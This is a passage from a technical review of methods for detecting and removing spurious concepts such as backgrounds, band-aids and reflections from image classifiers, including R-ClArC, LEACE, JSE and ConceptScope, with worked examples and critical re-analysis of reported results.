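For several artifacts at once, the corrected activation is

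$$a' = a - V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top (a - \bar a_{\text{clean}}),$$

where the columns of $V$ are the CAVs of the artifacts in $r(x)$ and $\bar a_{\text{clean}}$ is the average activation of images with none of them. The inverse prevents the correction from removing the same component twice when two CAVs overlap.

### Clean images vary along the artifact's direction

P-ClArC would not harm clean images if they all had the same value along the artifact's CAV. To check whether they did, Bareeva and colleagues computed the values for 500 random clean images and for all images with the artifact.

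One of their data sets comes from FunnyBirds, a program that renders artificial birds from five interchangeable parts, such as beaks and tails. They made two classes of birds, added a green box to a third of the class 0 training images and relabeled those images as class 1. The network learned to classify images with a green box as class 1. In a ResNet18, class 1 images without the box also had high values along the green-box direction, so correcting for the box pushes them toward class 0.

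On ISIC2019, clean images also varied along the "reflection" direction. Those with the highest values showed pale skin or white patches, which could matter for the diagnosis.

Bareeva and colleagues also compared the CAVs with the average direction of each class. In a version of FunnyBirds with ten classes and ten artifacts, the cosine similarity reached 0.90 in an EfficientNet. When directions overlap this much, removing an artifact also removes much of what distinguishes a class.

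These CAVs were better than most users could expect, because Bareeva and colleagues could generate pairs of images that differed only in the artifact and compute pattern-based CAVs from them. For the green box in the ResNet18, the average cosine similarity with the true change in activation was 0.82, compared with 0.56 for CAVs computed from ordinary training images. For band-aids in an EfficientNet, ordinary training images gave a similarity of −0.08, so the CAV was almost unrelated to band-aids.

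### How removing a concept can delete core features

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a linear classifier trained to detect a concept can pick up core features even when it doesn't need them. Training an SVM finds the dividing line farthest from the nearest images. If those images also differ in the core feature, tilting the line to use that feature too increases the distance.

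The following example has one unit for the bird and one for the background:

| Image | Activation | Distance, direction (0, 1) | Distance, direction (1, 1) | After projection along (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | (1, 1) | 1 | 1.41 | (0, 0) |
| Landbird on water | (−1, 3) | 3 | 1.41 | (−2, 2) |
| Waterbird on land | (1, −3) | 3 | 1.41 | (2, −2) |
| Landbird on land | (−1, −1) | 1 | 1.41 | (0, 0) |

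The second unit alone separates water from land perfectly. But the SVM chooses the direction $(1, 1)$, because this puts the nearest image 1.41 from the dividing line instead of 1. Projecting along this direction gives waterbirds on water and landbirds on land the same activation, so no classifier can tell them apart. A classifier that used only the first unit, and was therefore unbiased, would now fail on these two groups.

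*Iterative nullspace projection* (INLP) repeats this step. It trains a linear classifier to detect the concept, removes the activations' component along the classifier's direction, and continues until no linear classifier can detect the concept. Kumar and colleagues prove that the first step can mix the two kinds of features and that later steps can't undo this. After enough steps, nothing may be left of the activations.

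They tested this on text, starting with classifiers that didn't use the concept at all, so a good removal method should have left them unchanged. In one task, the classifier had to tell whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". Whenever the concept and the label were correlated, INLP eventually reduced the classifier to random guessing. Stopping earlier could also do harm. In an artificial task where the concept matched the label 80% of the time, the classifier relied on the concept more when its accuracy began to fall than it had at the start.

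These results don't apply directly to R-ClArC, because it projects only once per artifact and its pattern-based CAVs don't come from an SVM. But pattern-based CAVs also capture core features if the images with and without the artifact differ in other ways.

### LEACE and joint subspace estimation

*LEACE* (2023) derives a formula for removing all linear information about a concept while changing the activations as little as possible. "All linear information" means that the covariance between the new activations and the concept's label is zero. If the label $t$ of each image is known, the formula is simply

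$$a' = a - \frac{\mathrm{cov}(a, t)}{\mathrm{var}(t)}\,(t - \bar t).$$

The fraction is the pattern-based CAV. Apart from a shift that is the same for all images, this version subtracts the CAV only from images with the concept, so it is a conditional correction. Standard LEACE needs no labels for new images and applies the same linear map to all of them.

Small changes can still do harm, though. Suppose the bird unit is 1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds, there are equally many of each, and the background matches the bird 90% of the time. The unit then averages 0.8 on water and −0.8 on land. LEACE has to make these averages equal, so it subtracts 0.8 from images with water and adds 0.8 to images with land. A waterbird on water is then at 0.2, close to landbirds on land at −0.2, while a waterbird on land is at 1.8.

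This pattern appears in real networks. In *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2023) applied LEACE to a ResNet-50 on a version of Waterbirds in which 90% of the training images had matching backgrounds. In the two groups with matching backgrounds, accuracy fell from 98.4% to 61.1% and from 92.0% to 78.6%. In the two groups with misleading backgrounds, it rose from 77.5% to 91.1% and from 72.9% to 95.4%.

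Their own method, *joint subspace estimation* (JSE), looks for the directions of the concept and the class together:

1. Fit one linear classifier for the concept and one for the class at the same time, with the constraint that their directions are perpendicular.
2. Remove the class direction and fit both again, until no class direction is left. The concept direction found at this point is perpendicular to all the class directions.
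3. Remove this concept direction from the original activations and start over.
4. Stop when a new direction no longer helps to predict the concept, or predicts the class at least as well as the concept.

The last rule protects core features that happen to be correlated with the concept. After the removal, Holstege and colleagues fit a new last layer. Worst-group accuracy was as follows when the concept matched the class in 90% of the training data (MultiNLI is the task with contradicting sentences, here with exclamation marks as the concept):

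| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 72.4% | 55.3% | 49.7% |
| INLP | 71.8% | 57.4% | 48.1% |
| LEACE | 61.1% | 59.6% | 67.6% |
| JSE | 87.8% | 74.4% | 63.4% |

JSE did far better than the other methods on images but slightly worse than LEACE on text. Holstege and colleagues suspect that, for text, the concept and the class overlap in the network. JSE assumes that their directions are perpendicular. If they aren't, it finds the perpendicular directions that fit best, which may leave some of the concept or remove some of the class. JSE also needs labels for both the concept and the class.

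Two later papers address the same problem. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) adds to LEACE the condition that the covariance between the activations and the class label must stay the same. This condition can't help in the example with waterbirds at 0.2 and 1.8 if the network's only other unit is for the background. Any linear map that leaves no covariance with the background must then keep these two values in the same ratio. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) contrasts LEACE's condition with one that applies within each class. The bird unit has the same value for waterbirds on water and on land, so a correction within classes would leave it unchanged.

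### Results on FunnyBirds

Bareeva and colleagues compared R-ClArC with constant correction (P-ClArC) on the FunnyBirds images with the green box. Each cell shows the accuracy on clean images, then on images with the box:

| Correction | ResNet18 | VGG16 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% / 12.1% | 98.8% / 27.3% | 99.4% / 6.1% |
| Constant | 40.1% / 100% | 59.9% / 0.0% | 91.6% / 3.0% |
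| If the answer is class 1 | 40.1% / 100% | 98.8% / 27.3% | 99.4% / 6.1% |
| If the detector finds the box | 97.6% / 97.0% | 95.2% / 3.0% | 99.4% / 3.0% |
| If both | 97.6% / 97.0% | 98.8% / 27.3% | 99.4% / 6.1% |

Correction with the detector worked best on the ResNet18. It kept accuracy on clean images at 97.6%, compared with 98.8% before correction and 40.1% with constant correction. It also raised accuracy on images with the box from 12.1% to 97.0%.

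However, the percentages imply that the test set has 67 clean images of class 0, 100 clean images of class 1 and 33 images with the box, all of class 0. A classifier that always predicts class 0 would be right on $67/167 = 40.1\%$ of the clean images and on all the images with the box, which are exactly the results for constant correction. So constant correction apparently destroyed the network's ability to tell the birds apart, and R-ClArC limits this damage to images in which the detector finds a box. R-ClArC would probably classify a class 1 bird next to a green box as class 0, but the test set has no such images.

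On the VGG16, constant correction seems to have had the opposite effect, since answering "class 1" every time gives an accuracy of $100/167 = 59.9\%$. This explains why the condition on the predicted class left both accuracies unchanged. The condition selects images that the network already assigns to class 1, and the correction assigns them to class 1 again. R-ClArC therefore stays at 98.8% on clean images and at 27.3% on images with the box. The box's share of the relevance still fell from 22.7% to 11.3%, so someone who looked only at heat maps might have thought the correction had worked.

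In the version with ten artifacts, the artifacts appear only in images of class 0, in both the training and test sets. Constant correction lowered the ResNet18's accuracy on clean images from 93.3% to 3.6%, and R-ClArC with the class condition restored it to 93.3%. But this test has no images in which an artifact misleads the network, so it can measure the harm from correction but not any benefit.

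### Results on skin lesions

For ISIC2019, Bareeva and colleagues corrected for band-aids, skin markers and reflections. They measured accuracy on clean test images, on test images that really contain one of these artifacts, and on test images with a reflection pasted onto every one:

| Network and correction | Clean | Real artifacts | Pasted reflections |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, none | 83.3% | 80.4% | 50.1% |
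| ResNet18, constant | 61.0% | 80.4% | 45.1% |
| ResNet18, class condition | 83.3% | 80.4% | 59.5% |
| ResNet18, artifact condition | 83.0% | 82.1% | 46.2% |
| ResNet18, both conditions | 83.0% | 80.4% | 50.3% |
| VGG16, none | 79.5% | 78.6% | 20.1% |
| VGG16, constant | 63.8% | 76.8% | 56.8% |
| VGG16, class condition | 78.2% | 78.6% | 47.7% |
| VGG16, artifact condition | 79.2% | 82.1% | 27.6% |
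| VGG16, both conditions | 79.2% | 83.9% | 27.4% |
| EfficientNet-B0, none | 85.3% | 83.9% | 57.9% |
| EfficientNet-B0, constant | 51.5% | 60.7% | 51.7% |
| EfficientNet-B0, class condition | 78.6% | 58.9% | 65.7% |
| EfficientNet-B0, artifact condition | 83.5% | 60.7% | 59.8% |
| EfficientNet-B0, both conditions | 84.4% | 58.9% | 63.0% |

On the EfficientNet, constant correction reduced accuracy on clean images from 85.3% to 51.5%. R-ClArC with both conditions brought it back to 84.4%, slightly below the uncorrected model. R-ClArC can't reasonably be expected to improve accuracy on clean images, so any real benefit has to appear on images with artifacts.

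For the pasted reflections, accuracy rose by 8 to 28 points on all three networks with the class condition. With both conditions, the ResNet18 gained only 0.2 points.

The results on real artifacts are less encouraging. The percentages are consistent with 56 images containing them, so the VGG16's improvement from 78.6% to 83.9% amounts to three more correct answers. The EfficientNet went from 47 correct answers to 33. Some loss is expected, because real artifacts mostly appear with the class they are associated with, so relying on them helps. But the EfficientNet seems to have lost more than its reliance on artifacts. Its results on clean images under constant correction, including an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall for each class) of only 8.5%, match what it would get by labeling every lesion a nevus. If R-ClArC has the same effect on images that meet the condition,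 the EfficientNet will also label a melanoma next to a band-aid a nevus, which is the mistake the correction was supposed to prevent.

### What a missed or false trigger costs

If the trigger misses an artifact, the image keeps the original error. If it goes off on a clean image, the image suffers the same damage as under constant correction. With a share $f$ of false triggers, accuracy on clean images is roughly

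$$A = (1 - f)\,A_{\text{none}} + f\,A_{\text{constant}},$$

assuming that the affected images are typical. For the EfficientNet with the artifact condition, this gives $83.5 = (1-f) \cdot 85.3 + f \cdot 51.5$, so $f$ is about 5%.

The same calculation for the VGG16 and the pasted reflections suggests that the detector recognized only about a fifth of them, since conditional correction raised accuracy from 20.1% to 27.6%, while constant correction raised it to 56.8%. But the detector had been 93.4% accurate for reflections on held-out images. Perhaps the network represents pasted reflections differently from real ones. If so, the detector could also miss a new kind of artifact in a hospital.

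A detector with high accuracy in such a test can also trigger many false corrections in practice, where artifacts are rarer. Suppose 1% of 10,000 images have a band-aid, and the detector is right 95% of the time for images with and without one. It will correctly flag 95 images and wrongly flag 495, so about five out of six corrections will be applied to images without a band-aid.

Requiring both conditions reduces unnecessary corrections but misses more images that need correcting. On the VGG16, for example, accuracy on images with pasted reflections was 47.7% with the class condition alone and 27.4% with both. The class condition also depends on knowing which class the artifact favors. Bareeva and colleagues linked skin markers to nevi and benign keratosis, whereas Pahde and colleagues later linked them to malignant lesions. If a marker makes a network predict melanoma, a correction applied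 only to nevus predictions will never fix the error.

### Later work

One way to reduce the harm from false triggers is to improve the direction itself. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* trains the CAVs of many concepts together, with a penalty for any that aren't perpendicular to each other. In a test on CelebA, the spurious concept was a timestamp that often appeared with a white box. Constant correction with the usual CAV clearly reduced accuracy on clean images. The new CAV largely avoided this and also worked better on images with the timestamp. The method can only separate a concept from others that someone has labeled, and too strong a penalty makes the CAVs worse at recognizing their own concepts.

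*Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating* (2026) uses a different trigger to decide, for each search query, whether to debias CLIP. It compares how well the best match fits the query with how well that match fits examples of protected groups, such as women and men. If the match fits the query much better, the method leaves the fairness correction off. If the two fits are close, the method adjusts the model to balance the groups. This trigger would miss a match that fits the query very well but is still biased.

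*Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) replaces the yes-or-no decision with a weight between 0 and 1. Its method trains networks to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to an image. A small extra network estimates how much the background biases the answer, and the method subtracts the background's contribution to the class scores in proportion to that estimate. A slightly wrong estimate therefore makes the correction slightly wrong, instead of switching it fully on or off.

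The main recent independent comparison, Delzer and Bender's *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), tested P-ClArC and RR-ClArC under strong biases and with little data, but left out R-ClArC as too recent. Its results are still relevant to R-ClArC's triggers, because an artifact detector needs labeled examples. Delzer and Bender found that clustering heat maps, the usual way to obtain such labels automatically, has trouble with complex features and with groups that have very few images.

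## Correcting a finished classifier without bias labels

R-ClArC works on a finished classifier, but someone must first identify the artifacts and label examples of each. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) try to remove this requirement in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*. They assume a frozen network, whose weights can't be changed, and an *audit set* of held-out images with ordinary class labels. Their method uses the network's mistakes on the audit set to find concepts it probably misuses, then subtracts these concepts from the activations of every new image.

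### What the mistakes have in common

Suppose a classifier uses both the bird and the water to identify waterbirds. When it misses a waterbird, the bird is still in the picture, so the water is probably missing. When it labels a landbird as a waterbird, water in the picture probably caused the error. A spurious concept should therefore be rare among the missed members of a class (*false negatives*) and common among the images wrongly assigned to it (*false positives*), while a core feature should show the opposite pattern.

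To measure this, Vitry and colleagues take the following steps for each class:

1. Cut the audit images that the network assigns to the class into patches, and record each patch's activation at the last layer before the class scores.
2. Split these activations into a few concepts (ten for photographs) by *non-negative matrix factorization*. Each activation is then roughly a sum of concept vectors with coefficients of zero or more. A concept is *active* in an image if its coefficient is above zero.
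3. Collect the false negatives and false positives.
4. Nudge the activation $a$ of each of these images toward the right answer, $a' = a - d\,\nabla_a L$, where $L$ is the loss and $d$ the step size, and set negative values to zero.
5. Compare the active concepts before and after the nudge.

The *bias score* of concept $k$ is

$$S_k = \tfrac12\big(E_{\text{FN}} + E_{\text{FP}}\big).$$

Here $E_{\text{FN}}$ is the share of false negatives in which the nudge switches the concept on, minus the share in which it switches the concept off. $E_{\text{FP}}$ is the share of false positives in which the nudge switches the concept off, minus the share in which it switches the concept on.

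Suppose a layer has one unit for a waterbird's shape and one for water, and the classifier answers "waterbird" if $a_1 + a_2$ is above 1.5. A waterbird on land has activations $(1, 0)$, so the classifier misses it, giving "waterbird" a probability of 38%. A nudge with $d = 4$ adds $4 \cdot 0.62 \approx 2.49$ to both units, which gives $(3.49, 2.49)$. This switches on the water unit, while the shape unit was already active. A landbird on water has activations $(0, 2)$ and is a false positive. The nudge subtracts 2.49 from both units, which leaves $(0, 0)$ and switches the water unit off.

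Now suppose the audit set has 20 missed waterbirds and 10 false ones:

| Concept | Switched on in missed waterbirds | Switched off in false waterbirds | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 18 of 20 | 8 of 10 | 0.85 |
| Waterbird shape | 4 of 20 | 1 of 10 | 0.15 |

The nudge has less to do with this result than one might think. The network computes the class scores from this layer by a weighted sum, so with two classes the nudge has the same direction for every missed waterbird and the opposite direction for every false one. If it is large enough to switch a concept on in all the missed waterbirds and off in all the false ones, the score becomes

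$$S_k = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,(q_{\text{FP}} - q_{\text{FN}}),$$

where $q_{\text{FP}}$ and $q_{\text{FN}}$ are the shares of false positives and false negatives in which the concept was active to begin with. For water this gives $0.5 + 0.5 \cdot (0.8 - 0.1) = 0.85$. The real method is probably close to this case for concepts that support the class, since Vitry and colleagues use a step size of 20,000 and found that the score's reliability levels off for large steps.

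### The threshold of 0.55

A bias score above 0.55 for any class triggers the correction. Vitry and colleagues chose this threshold on data whose bias they knew. For Waterbirds, they had outlines of the birds, so they could compute what share of each concept's most typical patches was background. Above a score of 0.55, this share averaged more than 80%. They also used the outlines to choose the patch size and the number of concepts. The method needs no bias labels for a new data set, but Vitry and colleagues used bias-labelled data to choose its settings.

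By the formula above, a concept exceeds 0.55 if the share of false positives in which it is active is at least 10 percentage points higher than the share of false negatives. This condition is easy to meet, because a concept that supports the class and is equally common in both kinds of mistakes already scores 0.5. If the classifier makes few mistakes, such a concept can pass the threshold by chance.

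For the correction, Vitry and colleagues merge the concepts of all classes into one list and find the coefficients $u_k$ of each new image. They subtract the flagged concepts $B$ and rescale the result to the activation's original length:

$$a_{\text{sup}} = a - \sum_{k \in B} u_k w_k, \qquad a_{\text{new}} = \frac{\|a\|}{\|a_{\text{sup}}\|}\, a_{\text{sup}}$$

Here $w_k$ is the vector of concept $k$. The rescaling matters when a class score includes a constant. In the example, a waterbird on water has the activation $(1, 2)$. Subtracting the water component leaves $(1, 0)$, which is below the threshold of 1.5. Rescaling gives $(2.24, 0)$, and the classifier is right again.

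P-ClArC sets the artifact's component to its average on clean images, which someone has to identify. Vitry and colleagues set each flagged concept's coefficient to zero, so the correction changes only images in which a flagged concept is active. Subtracting water therefore can't help the classifier with an image of a waterbird on land. The prediction for that image improves only if the method also flags a concept that supports "landbird", such as vegetation, as it did on Waterbirds.

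### Results on Waterbirds and CelebA

Vitry and colleagues trained ten networks for each data set, a ResNet-18 for Waterbirds and a ResNet-50 for CelebA. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen concepts. The table shows worst-group accuracy, with the variation between runs:

| Correction | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9% ± 1.5 | 43.4% ± 2.5 |
| Flagged concepts removed | 63.8% ± 4.0 | 53.8% ± 4.1 |
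| Random concepts removed | 43.7% ± 8.5 | 45.4% ± 17.9 |

The paper calls the variation a standard error, but ten accuracies between 0% and 100% cannot have a standard error of 17.9 points, so the figures are probably standard deviations. If so, the method's advantage over random removal is clear on Waterbirds but uncertain on CelebA, where random removal often did as well.

On Waterbirds, average test accuracy rose from 82.1% to 86.4%, and accuracy on waterbirds rose from 69.1% to 77.6%. Given the sizes of the test groups, these figures imply that the network improved where it should have, on landbirds and on waterbirds on land, while its accuracy on waterbirds on water hardly changed (from about 92% to 91%). The flagged concepts also look right, since an automatic labeling tool described their patches with words like "bamboo" for landbirds and "wave" for waterbirds.

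The same calculation gives a different result for CelebA. Accuracy rose for both blond men and blond women (from about 84% to 89% for the women) and fell slightly for people who aren't blond. Simply making the classifier more likely to predict "blond" would produce the same pattern, so the original classifier with a shifted decision threshold would have been a useful control.

It is also unclear what the method removed on CelebA. The flagged concepts include hair, lips, eyebrows and foreheads, and their average correlation with gender was 0.16, only slightly higher than the 0.12 of the other concepts. On Waterbirds, the correlations with the background were 0.39 and 0.15. Gender shows in many parts of a face, and a method that works on small patches can only detect parts of it. One flagged concept for "blond" consists of patches of blond hair. Vitry and colleagues suspect that it represents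 the length or shape of the hair, but it could also partly represent the core feature.

### Colored MNIST

Colored MNIST (or ColorMNIST) is a dataset of handwritten digits in which color is the spurious concept, and researchers use several versions of it. In Vitry and colleagues' version, each of the ten digits has its own color in 95% of the training images. Because they could recolor the images at will, they tried three audit sets. Without correction, worst-group accuracy was 31.2%.

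| Colors in the audit set | Concepts flagged, on average | Flagged concepts removed | Random concepts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 4.9 | 23.0% | 11.1% |
| Unrelated to the digit | 5.7 | 15.0% | 4.6% |
| Assigned to different digits | 2.7 | 30.4% | 19.1% |

The correction lowered accuracy less than random removal did, but it never helped, and accuracy was lower the more concepts it removed. Vitry and colleagues suggest that color and shape overlap in the network, so removing one also removes part of the other. The correction may also have failed because it flagged only about three to six concepts, while there are ten colors. It never flagged gray, the color of the nines. Removing some colors may have made the network depend more on the others, much as in UrbanCars.

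They also applied the method to networks trained on digits with random colors, which had no color bias to correct. It still flagged one or two concepts on average, and worst-group accuracy fell from 88.3% to 82.4% with one audit set and to 75.5% with another. No concept in these networks scored above 0.7, so a threshold of 0.7 would have flagged none. On the biased digits, the flagged concepts began to match the colors reliably at about the same threshold. The best threshold seems to depend on the data, and there is no obvious way to choose it without bias labels.

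### Mistakes as raw material

The method can find a spurious association only if the classifier's mistakes reveal it. As with HSFM, the standard Waterbirds validation split makes this easier. Half of its waterbirds are on land, and a network with 45.9% accuracy in that group misclassifies about 72 of them. If waterbirds appeared on water as often as in training, it would misclassify about seven. Vitry and colleagues describe their Waterbirds audit set as biased but also write that its images come from the validation split. If they used the standard split, their results show how the method performs with many informative mistakes, which the owner of a deployed classifier may not have.

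In an appendix, Vitry and colleagues compare their results with those of JTT, Group DRO and deep feature reweighting, which use group labels and reached 87% to 93% on Waterbirds and 81% to 89% on CelebA. The Waterbirds figures exaggerate the difference because those methods used ResNet-50, a larger network than Vitry and colleagues' ResNet-18. In Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments, ResNet-50 reached 74.9% with standard training alone, more than the ResNet-18 did after correction. On CelebA, the two networks scored similarly before correction (43.4% and 46.9%), so the gap of 27 to 35 points is more meaningful.

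The appendix leaves out a comparison with retraining the last layer, which would matter more in practice. Anyone who can subtract concepts inside a network can also replace its last layer, and the audit set has the class labels needed to do so. Fitting a new last layer on the audit set, with the classes balanced, would show whether the search for concepts is worth the extra work. Mertia and colleagues, who also work without bias labels, do add a linear map and a new last layer to a frozen CLIP model. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 73.7% to 80.0%, although they tuned the method's thresholds separately for each data set.

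### Finding a bias before it causes mistakes

Méndez, Bontempo and colleagues (2025), in *CUBIC*, need no misclassified images. Their method works for linear classifiers on top of CLIP, which assigns similar vectors to a picture and to a text that describes it. A direction that separates two classes of pictures can therefore also be applied to words. For a concept $C$, such as "bamboo forest", and a word $\mathcal{L}$ that fits every image in the data, such as "bird", the score is

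$$\cos \alpha_C = n \cdot \frac{t(\mathcal{L}, C) - t(\mathcal{L})}{\|t(\mathcal{L}, C) - t(\mathcal{L})\|}.$$

Here $t$ is CLIP's vector for a text, and $n$ is the unit vector perpendicular to the classifier's dividing plane. If the score is positive, adding "bamboo forest" to "bird" moves the text's vector toward class 1.

Méndez and colleagues compute this score for about 160,000 concepts from a collection of image captions. Many of the highest-scoring concepts are legitimate, such as "spectacles" for a classifier that detects glasses. A language model therefore removes all concepts related to the class, supplying the outside knowledge about what counts as spurious.

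The CUBIC paper tested its score on classifiers with biases of different strengths. For each classifier, it averaged how much water in the picture raised accuracy on waterbirds and how much it lowered accuracy on landbirds. This average and CUBIC's score ranked the classifiers almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.99). But a score of zero does not mean that a classifier is unbiased. Two classifiers with almost no bias scored 0.03 to 0.05, while one that water biased toward "landbird" by 11 points scored −0.002. CUBIC can therefore show which of two classifiers depends more on water, but not whether either needs correcting.

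Finding the right concept among 160,000 is also harder than scoring a known one. Across many versions of CelebA with different classes and biases, CUBIC ranked the concept with the strongest effect first 21% of the time and in its top five 37% of the time. The figures for B2T, an earlier method that extracts keywords from captions of misclassified images, were 4% and 14%. CUBIC would probably do worse on medical images, since CLIP must have learned a concept for the score to be meaningful.

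### Learning from confident answers

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement*, look at the opposite end of the data, the images that a biased classifier gets right with the most confidence. They reason that such images contain the easy cues, and that easy cues tend to be spurious. Their *confidence-guided bias concept mining* has four steps:

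1. Train an image generator that has to rebuild each picture from a set of separate vectors, each ideally standing for one concept.
2. Train a linear classifier on these vectors, and keep the most confident images of each class.
3. Average each concept's vector over these images, and measure how much the average moves the classifier's output.
4. Take the concepts that rank high for both classes, and use them to give every training image a guessed group label.

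Group DRO then trains a classifier with the guessed labels, so this method doesn't correct a finished one. On its own, the mining raised worst-group accuracy from 75.0% to 85.6% on Waterbirds and from 67.4% to 84.4% on CelebA. XRM, an earlier way of guessing groups from a classifier's behavior, did slightly better (86.3% and 84.6%). Combining the two and adding a separate branch of the network for the spurious concept raised worst-group accuracy to 90.8% and 91.8%.

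The guessed labels were right for only half of the blond men in the training set, the group for which they matter most. Zhao and colleagues also chose which version of each network to test by its worst-group accuracy on validation images, and measuring that normally requires true group labels. The ranking does not distinguish spurious concepts from core features, so if the core feature is the easiest cue, it will rank first and the method will treat it as the bias.

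### An agent that tests hypotheses

To check whether a classifier relies on water, a person would test it on pictures with and without water. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes SAIA, a program that automates such tests. A language model plans the experiments and writes the code for them, and SAIA can generate pictures, edit them and run the classifier on them. After SAIA reaches a conclusion, such as "teddy bears score higher in educational settings", another copy of the language model describes ten pictures that should score high if the conclusion is right and ten that should score low. If the classifier's scores don't separate the two sets well enough, SAIA starts another round with new hypotheses. It usually stops after two to four rounds, and ten rounds cost about three dollars.

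Li and colleagues tested SAIA on 130 artificial classifiers with known biases, such as a bird detector whose score drops when the picture has no beach. SAIA's descriptions matched the classifiers' behavior more closely with each round, and more closely than those of earlier agents, which don't check their conclusions. In real models, SAIA found that CLIP recognizes teachers partly by the classroom and scientists by the laboratory, and that YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to find pedestrians.

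SAIA did worse on biases that go against common expectations, such as an apron detector that gives men higher scores, perhaps because the language model has learned the same expectations. It also had difficulty with classifiers that had two biases. It found both in 80% of cases when a high score required both attributes, but in only 20% when either was enough, probably because it stopped after finding one. Correcting only that bias could cause the same problem as in UrbanCars. Each percentage comes from only five classifiers. SAIA ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a current language model might do better.

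Two newer methods also search without bias labels. *UNBOX* (2026) needs only a classifier's output probabilities, so it can examine a model whose activations are inaccessible. *SPELUNKA* (2026) uses image captions and a language model to look for unexpected associations in models like CLIP. Like CUBIC and SAIA, they describe what they find in words, so correcting the classifier requires something further, such as new training images or a direction in the activations.

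## Measuring concept bias in ImageNet before training

CUBIC and SAIA examine an existing classifier, but one can also look for biases in the training images before training. *ConceptScope* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method that needs class labels but no concept labels. It found that about 75% of ImageNet's pictures of leatherback sea turtles were taken on beaches and only 15% underwater.

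### Concepts from a sparse autoencoder

ConceptScope gets its concepts from a CLIP model, which divides an image into 256 patches and computes a vector $z$ of 1,024 numbers for each. A single one of these numbers rarely corresponds to one concept. Choi and colleagues therefore train a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network that rewrites each vector as a much longer list of units, only a few of which are active at a time:

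$$f(z) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^\top z\big), \qquad \hat z = W_{\text{dec}}^\top f(z)$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimizes $\|z - \hat z\|^2 + \lambda \|f(z)\|_1$, where the first term penalizes lost information and the second penalizes activity in the units. (The paper prints the second term with $z$ in place of $f(z)$. That must be a slip, because $z$ is fixed and the term would have no effect.)

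The SAE has 32,768 units and was trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. Choi and colleagues dropped units that didn't respond strongly to any image and units that responded to too many, which left 3,103. The language model GPT-4o named each unit based on the five images that activate it most, at a total cost of about seven dollars. The names are only for human readers and aren't used in the calculations.

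An image's activation for a concept is the average over its patches. The *concept strength* $s_{c,y}$ is the average of these image activations over all images of class $y$.

### Separating the turtle from the beach

Turtle shells are common in pictures of turtles too, so a high strength alone doesn't make a concept spurious. To find out which concepts define the class, ConceptScope hides parts of the images. Let $x_{-c}$ be the image without the patches that show concept $c$, and $x_c$ the image with only those patches. $P(y \mid x)$ is the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for the image and for the name of the class. *Necessity* $N$, *sufficiency* $S$ and the *alignment score* $A$ are

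$$N = \mathrm{avg}_x \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x_{-c})}, \qquad S = \mathrm{avg}_x \frac{P(y \mid x_c)}{P(y \mid x)}, \qquad A = \frac{N + S}{2}.$$

For one picture of a freight car, the similarity was 0.25. It fell to 0.20 without the patches for "freight train" and rose to 0.27 with only those patches, which gives $N = 1.25$, $S = 1.08$ and $A = 1.17$. Hiding the graffiti on the car barely changed the similarity, so $N$ is about 1 for graffiti. Showing only the graffiti lowered the similarity, so $S$ is below 1. If the similarity fell to 0.20, for example, $S$ would be 0.8 and $A$ would be 0.9.

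ConceptScope computes $A$ for the 20 strongest concepts of each class. It labels a concept as *target* if its score is above the class's mean score plus $\alpha$ standard deviations, and as *context* otherwise. Across six data sets, $\alpha = 0$ separated the two best on average.

These scores depend on CLIP's associations. If CLIP links beaches closely enough with the words "sea turtle", ConceptScope could mistake the beach for a target concept and never check it for bias. To test for this, Choi and colleagues pasted 100 albatrosses onto ocean and forest backgrounds. CLIP's average similarity to the word "albatross" was higher for the ocean (0.281) than for the forest (0.252). But on the ocean pictures, the alignment score was lower for "ocean" (0.83) than for "seabird" (1.05), so ConceptScope correctly classified the ocean as context.

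That is one fairly easy example. Choi and colleagues also repeated the sorting with three CLIP models trained on different collections, and the results agreed almost perfectly (a Cohen's kappa of 0.875, where 1 is full agreement). But all three models learned from captioned web images, so they may share associations, such as the one between watermarks and cartons.

### When a context concept counts as a bias

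ConceptScope flags a context concept as a *bias* if its strength is at least one standard deviation above the mean of the class's context concepts:

$$s_{c,y} \;\geq\; \mu_y + \sigma_y$$

Suppose freight cars have ten context concepts. Railroad tracks have a strength of 0.30, graffiti 0.25 and the other eight 0.05 each. The mean is 0.095 and the standard deviation is 0.091. The threshold is their sum, 0.186, so ConceptScope flags tracks and graffiti. In real data, it flags an average of 2.45 concepts per class.

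The rule only compares concepts within a class. In a version of Waterbirds where both kinds of birds appear equally often in forests and on the ocean, forest and ocean might each have a strength of 0.20 in both classes, and eight minor concepts might each have a strength of 0.02. The threshold is then 0.128, so ConceptScope flags forest and ocean as biases of both classes, although neither helps to tell the birds apart. Subtracting a concept's strength in the other classes would avoid this, since the difference here is zero.

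A strong bias can also keep a weaker one from being flagged. If one concept has a strength of 0.60, another has 0.15 and eight others have 0.02 each, the threshold is 0.265. The second concept falls below it, despite being more than seven times as strong as each of the eight minor ones. If someone removed the first concept from the images and measured again, the second would be flagged.

A concept's size also affects its strength, because strength is an average over patches. A ruler that covers 10 of the 256 patches in every image of a class, with an activation of 1, has a strength of 0.04, while a sky that fills half the picture in only a tenth of the images has a strength of 0.05. Small artifacts therefore tend to have low strengths, even if they appear in every image.

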